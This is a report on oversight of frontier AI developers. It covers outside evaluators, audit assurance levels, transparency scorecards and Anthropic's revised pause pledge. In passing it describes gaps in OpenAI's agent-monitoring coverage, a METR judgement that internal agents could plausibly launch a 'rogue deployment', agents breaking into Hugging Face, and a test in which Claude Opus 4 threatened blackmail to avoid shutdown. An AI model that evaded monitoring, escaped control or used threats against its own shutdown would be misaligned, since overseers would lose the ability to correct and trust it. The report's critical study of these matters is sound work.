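CAISI's findings are not binding. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and they do not give CAISI the export powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

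UK AISI has had similar access to OpenAI's models. In 2025 it tested whether ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 would help someone misuse biology. TMCnet reports that OpenAI supplied prototypes, its internal policies and model variants with some protections lifted. The institute could also read the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. The two teams met weekly. The institute sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and these led OpenAI to retrain models and change how it enforced its policies.

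Leading developers pledged in 2023 to share their models with the British institute. Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had allowed any testing before release. Developers can therefore take a year or more to provide access they promised voluntarily, and outsiders may not know whether they have.

### The private evaluators

The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research are the best-known outside testers of frontier models. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that both, along with the company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), had tested early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outsiders tested GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive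 people, plan laboratory work and hack.

METR also compared four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), using models and information about their practices that the companies shared. It concluded that the companies' internal AI agents were plausibly capable of launching a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing or approving, and that they plausibly had both a reason and a chance to do so.

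On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its work from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It can see unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.
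- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
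- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

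OpenAI also linked the programme to the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI counts the four groups as its external auditor, it met the December deadline six weeks early. But these assessments focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, while the Accord also covers biological and chemical threats. thezvi points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

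Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In October Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

None of the examiners below can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually sign a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, so some terms remain unclear.

| Examiner | Who pays | What it may see | How long it has | Whether it can publish without the developer's consent |
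|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | No fixed period; tests before and after release | Unclear; the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency |
| UK AISI | British government | At OpenAI, non-public model variants and internal safety policies | Continuing work, with weekly meetings in 2025 | Unclear |
| METR | Donors; it took no fee for investigating OpenAI's summer incident | At OpenAI, one large training run and its monitoring records | Three weeks for its summer test of OpenAI's monitoring | Its conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential details |
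| Apollo Research | Unclear | At OpenAI, unreleased models, training data and approved staff | Four months | Its conclusions, with limits on confidential details and on what staff say |
| Irregular | Developers commission its tests | Early and final versions of a model, as with o3 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Auditor under the Accord | The company it audits | Whatever its contract allows | No date for finishing | Undefined; it reports to a committee of the company's board |

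### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, offers a scale for comparing these different examinations. Under its definition of an audit, an outside party uses "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

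The definition covers the whole company because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might confirm that Larkfield's public chatbot is well controlled but never see an unreleased coding agent that Larkfield's engineers use with far broader permissions. Larkfield might also relax a filter a week after the audit, which would make the report out of date. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, and higher levels of assurance rule out more of them.

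| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What can still escape it | When it becomes feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers and reasoning from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now |
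| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full, and major decisions as the company makes them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
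| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus checks on the computing hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. A level 1 auditor mostly believes what the company says. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers are using. A level 4 auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat, a standard Brundage and colleagues take from arms control verification. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

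They found that practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Evaluators had little access and mostly made one-off assessments, and developers often updated their systems without inviting them back. The tests focused on models and rarely covered how a company makes decisions. Developers' public reports sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods.

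The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would call such work a confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider examines how well the developer did its own assessment. Three of the paper's listed authors work for METR, which is a reason to treat the grade with caution. The paper also concedes that a level 1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

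### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for something closer to an inspection, testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed in the building.

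METR found several weaknesses that could have let some agent activity go unmonitored. It estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Even with this much access, METR could not establish exactly how much the system covered.

OpenAI reported that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. OpenAI also widened the system, which now covers all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations and internal use of its coding agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The evaluators' work doesn't fully explain this expansion, which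 was already under way while they were there, but OpenAI said their findings helped strengthen its safeguards during it.

This test belongs at level 1 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, although its access was deeper than that level requires. Like a level 2 auditor, the researchers read code and tested the system directly instead of relying on the company's description. But they had three weeks, while a level 2 audit takes months. They examined one control and did not review OpenAI's release decisions or incident record. They also did not return to check the repairs, whereas a level 2 auditor does some continuous monitoring.

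UK AISI's 2025 work on biological misuse is also at level 1. Its access fits that level well: the institute had several variants of a model, protections switched off, readable reasoning and some internal documents. The weekly meetings made the work more than a one-time check. But it covered one kind of risk in two products, and nothing in the published account suggests that the institute examined how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release. Because level 1 includes interviews about how the company governs itself, a strict grader might put the work just below it.

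If Apollo gets the access described in the agreement, its four months of work at OpenAI could reach level 2 for the single question it covers, but not for the company as a whole.

### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. Both groups said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

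Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a dispute about these rights that autumn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts.

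Companies have real secrets to protect, and an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could pass the method to a rival, even by accident. But the same fact may be both a trade secret and the best evidence that a model is dangerous, and the company decides whether to disclose it. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer.

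More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter listing minimum conditions for evaluators, among them control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Money, staff and conflicts of interest

METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). At the estimated $1 million or so each, level 2 audits of all six Accord signatories would cost roughly $6 million, or a little more if the auditors needed longer.

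Qualified staff are harder to find. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. An evaluator that sent a six-person team, the size of Apollo's, to each of the six signatories would need 36 people for one type of risk, and they would have to understand frontier models well enough to notice what the signatories had missed. The large accounting and consulting firms could supply staff faster, but Desai, whose firm competes for this work, argues that audits need both technical evaluators and people trained in assurance.

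The companies may make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that one protection for trade secrets under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would also prevent a small evaluator from comparing developers and make it more dependent on a single one. METR, for example, has agreed to work at OpenAI and has been discussing a pilot at Anthropic.

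Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Such funding would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat experiment, though in Gujarat the researchers also chose the auditors. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes government licensing of private verifiers. He warned that evaluators who rely on the big developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

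Refusing fees does not remove the problem, because evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR took no payment for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The visit, planned for two days, grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of records only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their conclusions. They also acknowledged, according to Reuters, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. This is unusually direct evidence that a non-profit with no fee at stake still considers how a developer will react.

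Goodfire also has a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer. This is useful work, but Desai argues that a firm that helped design a company's controls is poorly placed to judge them. The same objection would apply if Goodfire later audited models it had helped improve.

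In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the dismissals may make other staff less open with evaluators.

### The objection that evaluators are activists

Trump's advisers objected to both evaluators' science and their ties to effective altruism. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised "scheming evaluations", which test whether a model will secretly pursue its own aims. The institute found that many relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Trump adviser David Sacks took this as confirmation that researchers design such tests to produce headlines.

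His best example was a test in which Anthropic's researchers let models read a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Much of the press coverage did not mention that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options until blackmail was one of the few left. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the test as a way to show people what the risks look like. The test shows that a model can behave this way under extreme pressure, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

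The criticism is fair for that kind of test but barely applies to much of what evaluators do. OpenAI's engineers could check whether CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked, and the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found were also checkable. It also matters that a government evaluator raised the criticism, because such criticism is how weak methods get corrected.

Evaluators who fear AI may also exaggerate its dangers, whereas the auditors in Gujarat reported less pollution than there was. Under the Accord, the developer picks the evaluator and can avoid anyone it considers an alarmist, so leniency seems the bigger risk. Having a second evaluator with different views repeat a sample of the tests would help with both biases. Officials' suspicion may also be easing, because Eastland reported that some of the evaluators most likely to do these reviews had already met with CAISI.

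### Which parts exist

Competent evaluators exist, and the government tests models with developers' consent. Both have found real faults that developers then said they had fixed. Donors and investors are funding this work, at least for now.

Outside evaluators have only partial access to frontier models. OpenAI has opened more of its work to outsiders than the paper by Brundage and colleagues described a year earlier, but only on narrow questions and for weeks or months at a time. Anthropic's arrangements are still developing, and much less is public about outside access at Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Evaluators have a partial right to publish. METR has funding that does not come from developers, but not every evaluator does, and no one has set up the pooled fund that Anthropic favours.

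Standards are also incomplete. According to Desai, the accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures AI risks, now offer a joint examination that combines a conventional review of a firm's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. This could help businesses that buy AI agents, but it is not a standard for judging whether a developer's next model could help someone make a pathogen.

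No federal body supervises the auditors, and no examiner can make a developer act on a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose filling the first gap with a counterpart to the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the authority to revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's governor signed two laws in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

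## Scorecards that compare promises with published conduct

Anyone can compare a company's promises with what it has published, so scorecards cover many more companies than outside evaluators have reached. But the scores depend on what the companies choose to publish.

### Eight promises and 480 judgements

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, which covers the 2023 White House pledges. They split the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, called indicators, each quoted from the White House text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They scored each of the 16 signatories yes or no on every indicator, making 480 judgements in total.

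Wang and colleagues accepted only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and read the documents it found. Two of the researchers then scored every item separately, giving a source and a quotation each time. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, compared with about half if they had answered at random. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges.

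OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in their published abstract and 53.3% in their results section. The company scores listed in the text average 52.5%, while those in the full table average 53.3% because Palantir and Scale AI have higher scores there.

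The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three indicators each. Palantir's score is again inconsistent, with zero in the text and full marks in the table. If the table is right, the average is 22.9% and ten companies scored zero.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself accounts for a little of this lead, because Wang and colleagues accepted it as evidence for two indicators on sharing information. Those indicators are together worth 6.7 points, so most of the 34-point gap has other causes. One may be that the promises were written with frontier developers in mind and suited some of the other signatories poorly.

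### How OpenAI reached 83%

The score is the number of indicators met, divided by 30.

| Commitment | Indicators | Met by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 2 |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 4 |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 5 |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 3 |
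| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **25** |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. It lost three points for publishing no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, empowered trust and safety teams, or efforts to help citizens understand the technology. It lost the other two for not reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses.

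Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, weighs three and a half times as much as rewards for outsiders, which has two. If each commitment counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85%. The change would matter more for Google and Microsoft because it would reverse their order, from Google leading 77% to 73% to Microsoft leading 74% to 72%.

Some points took little or no effort to earn. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic all four labelling points by default because it made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling, several of them by default, which made it the best-kept promise by score. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by NIST.

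### Conduct that nobody publishes

A company that keeps a promise but publishes no evidence of it scores the same as one that breaks it. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, meets 27 of the 30 indicators in practice but publishes evidence for only 15. It scores 50%, while Brackwater, which meets 18 and publishes evidence for all of them, scores 60%. Each promise kept without published evidence lowers a company's score by 3.3 points. If OpenAI does have an insider-threat programme that it hasn't described, a score based on its actual conduct would be 86.7%.

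A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a company did nothing. Adobe wrote that it red-teams its image generator internally but did not make clear which risks it tests for, so it got no point. Amazon described its red-teaming but not the results, so it did not get the point for reporting on adversarial tests.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on, on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and model use. The index doesn't compare companies' conduct with their promises, but it has run three times.

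In October 2023 researchers scored ten companies using public information, invited them to rebut their scores, and arrived at an average of 37 out of 100. Seven months later they used the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports, and the average rose to 58. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that much of the rise came from information the companies had not published before, covering 16.6 indicators on average. Several, for example, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, so their scores could have risen without any change in their conduct.

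The average fell to 41 in December 2025, the latest edition. Part of the drop probably reflects a real decline in transparency. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the researchers also changed the indicators and made several harder to meet, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions. They also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

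Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. IBM's rose to 95, the highest in the index's history.

IBM had scored only 53% on the White House pledges. The Frontier Model Forum's members led that ranking but came in the middle of this one. The two studies share two authors and a method, so their results probably differ mostly because of the questions used. A company can be very open about its training data, as IBM was, while publishing little about red-teaming.

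### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert opinion instead of a checklist. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, published in July, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They also surveyed the companies, and five replied.

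Seven reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area and then averaged the six area grades.

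The index has had four editions, and the grades below are from the first and the last two. The first edition's grades come from a forum post quoting an IEEE Spectrum article, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives an exact grade only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | December 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
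| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The leaders improved after the first edition and then stopped improving, while several of the weaker companies got worse. Small changes mean little, though. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 of a point. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the last two editions, and one reviewer joined the panel.

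xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, because the reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. But xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time, so the reviewers had less to go on.

The survey lets companies earn credit for things they have not published. Google DeepMind has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it described the policy to the institute and scored 5.6 out of 10 for its quality, just behind Anthropic's 5.7. Companies also sometimes admitted weaknesses in the survey. OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad internal use.

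The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues faced a similar lack of disclosure about weights but scored it as zero.

Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's outlook as much as safe conduct. Companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. They also get credit for signing other voluntary commitments, so a company can raise its grade by making a promise. The gain is small, however, since Mistral signed both the 2024 Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and still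 came last.

Reviewers also found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and one wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit". Brundage and colleagues had counted METR's review of an Anthropic report as one of the first low-level audits, so experts disagree about what counts as an audit.

In July, the four highest-ranked companies also drew criticism for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. A scorecard that compares companies only with their current promises would miss this retreat, because a looser promise is easier to keep. Future of Life Institute reviewers saw the change because they compared successive versions of the companies'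 frameworks. Even so, Anthropic kept the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-.

### Counting the Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that others joined later. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Publication by a fixed date is much easier to check than a promise to protect children.

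METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* simply lists which companies have published policies. An undated version, which still describes xAI's framework as a draft, lists 11 published policies and seven companies that had agreed to the commitments but published nothing. One of the seven, Nvidia, has since signed the Accord. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR warns that listing a document does not mean it endorses the contents.

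The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, checking whether companies had met every part of the promise. Most had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Meta had published a framework but had not done everything it promised, so whether it passes depends on which test is used.

A year and a half later, the Future of Life Institute's index listed Meta as having "substantially implemented" its framework, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's were still in progress. But a modest framework is easier to implement in full, and the index's reviewers gave Meta's a C-, compared with a C+ for OpenAI's and a C for Google DeepMind's. Z.ai and Mistral, which had both signed, still had no published framework in June 2026, about 16 months after the deadline.

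### The elections accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. Its eight commitments included detecting fake material and teaching voters to recognise it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours binding rules, praised the accord at the time and assessed the signatories a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

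Its researchers relied on what the companies had reported on three occasions. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the signatories in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half sent a progress report for the accord's website that September. In December the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 signatories, and 12 replied. Companies were evidently more willing to give information to a senator than to the public or a research institute, even though the accord had promised transparency.

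For each commitment, the researchers decided whether a company had reported meeting it, reported partly meeting it, or reported nothing, and they took every claim as true. They added a "not applicable" rating for cases such as political content moderation at Arm, which designs processors. A company's final rating on each commitment was the best it had earned on any of the three occasions.

Even on these generous terms, the companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments each time they reported. Many answers were also too vague to earn the top rating. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. Google gave Warner a much better answer, detailing its election information panels and a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund.

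The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. This doesn't show that the accord worked, because the fakes might have been ineffective even without it.

### How the designs differ

| Scorecard | Who scores | What counts as evidence | What happens with a vague promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two researchers, then the whole team | The company's own publications | A yes for a minimum constructive step |
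| Future of Life Institute | Seven reviewers, whose individual grades are secret | Public material, news reports and a company survey | Each reviewer decides |
| Wan and colleagues | The research team | Companies' reports, or public material where there is none | Not an issue, because the team writes its own indicators |
| METR | METR staff | Whether a framework is public | The list tracks publication only |
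| Brennan Center | Its researchers | Companies' answers to three requests | A "partly met" rating |

Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no answers are the easiest to check, because the paper gives the reason for each of the 480. But a yes doesn't show whether a company's effort is token or serious. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues knew this but gave the point to apply the same standard to every company. They question whether promises this broad mean anything.

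The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can weigh the good against the bad in such a case. But readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed, or whether one strict grader lowered a company's grade. The index is therefore more useful for judging overall quality than for determining whether a company kept a given promise.

### What companies say in reply

The companies' strongest defence is that only one commitment, the one on public reporting, required them to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and concede that a company may have kept its promises without leaving public evidence. They reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made the promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. This justifies the scoring, but a low score does not prove that a company broke its word.

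Companies can also defend withholding information on security grounds, since describing in detail how they protect model weights could help a thief. The researchers accept that full openness would be dangerous, but point out that at least one company met every indicator on weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. That is fair, although a company can satisfy an indicator with a sentence in a policy document. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats because its safety framework mentions a programme to manage them. That disclosure is harmless, but outsiders learn almost nothing from it about whether the programme would catch anyone.

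Some companies have published accounts of how they kept the pledges. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing pledge by releasing documents about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting but not for sharing, which they took to mean passing on information that isn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but got no point because it hadn't specified that the programme covers its AI systems. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments.

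The researchers want future commitments to specify what counts as keeping them and to fit each signatory's business. The Brennan Center proposes going beyond progress reports by having signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, similar to the one that paid auditors in Gujarat.

### Why a high score doesn't show an effect

OpenAI's 83%, like the count of Larkfield's tests, does not show what the company would have done without the pledge. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments.

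Comparing signatories with other companies at one date has the same problem. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, seven of which signed in Seoul. By June 2026, five of those seven had published a framework and neither of the other two had. But the two non-signers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are both Chinese and work under different rules, so the difference may not be due to signing. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so Seoul can't have prompted it. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's code of practice score slightly higher on transparency than non-signatories, but more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

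Researchers could also score documents published before July 2023 on the 30 indicators and subtract that score from the later one. But the whole industry was publishing more in those years as customers and governments asked more questions, so the difference would not measure the pledge's effect alone.

A better comparison is between how much signatories improved and how much similar companies that didn't sign improved. Suppose signatories met 12 indicators on average before the pledge and 20 afterwards, while the other companies went from 6 to 11. The signatories gained 8 and the others 5, so the pledge might account for the difference of 3. This works only if both groups would have improved equally without the pledge. That is doubtful for the 2023 pledges, because xAI and Mistral, the obvious non-signers, were new companies with almost no record from before the announcement.

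Apple and the Accord offer better chances to test whether pledges change conduct. Apple signed the White House pledges in July 2024, a year after its rivals, so its documents from the year between show what it published without having signed. Researchers could score the Accord's six signatories, along with Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out, on what they had published by 28 September 2026, the day before the signing, and again in a year. Eight companies are too few for a firm statistical answer, and Microsoft or Amazon might hire an auditor anyway to keep up with their rivals. The comparison would still be a better test than the final score of any company that signed.

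## What companies did when a promise became costly

Publishing a promised report takes a company some staff time, but keeping a promise to stop training a model could lose it the lead. The public record of how companies handled these more demanding promises is uneven. Keeping one often leaves no visible trace, and outsiders usually learn that one was broken only if somebody leaks it or the company rewrites a public document. Anthropic appears in most of the known cases, both of promises kept and of promises broken, probably because it made more specific promises than its rivals and keeps the old versions online. Developers that never promised to pause can't appear in the record as having broken that promise. The cases can therefore show that a given behavior occurs, but not how often.

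### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, set AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models before it could meet the safeguards for their level. The promise did not depend on anyone else. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a company statement from the same year, described the policy as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and suggested that the pause was their most notable feature.

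On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, the company lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that could compress two years of AI progress into one) and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

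Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has trained a highly capable model but needs four more months to secure it against theft. Brackwater will have a similar model in two months, with weak safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2023 wording, Larkfield would have to pause. Under the 2026 wording, it could carry on, because it has no clear lead and its rival isn't careful. It would have to publish its reasoning, and its board would have to approve if the argument relied heavily on rivals being just as dangerous. Like the pledge in the game that Han and colleagues modelled, the new promise depends on what rivals do, but Anthropic concedes that it often won't know what they are doing.

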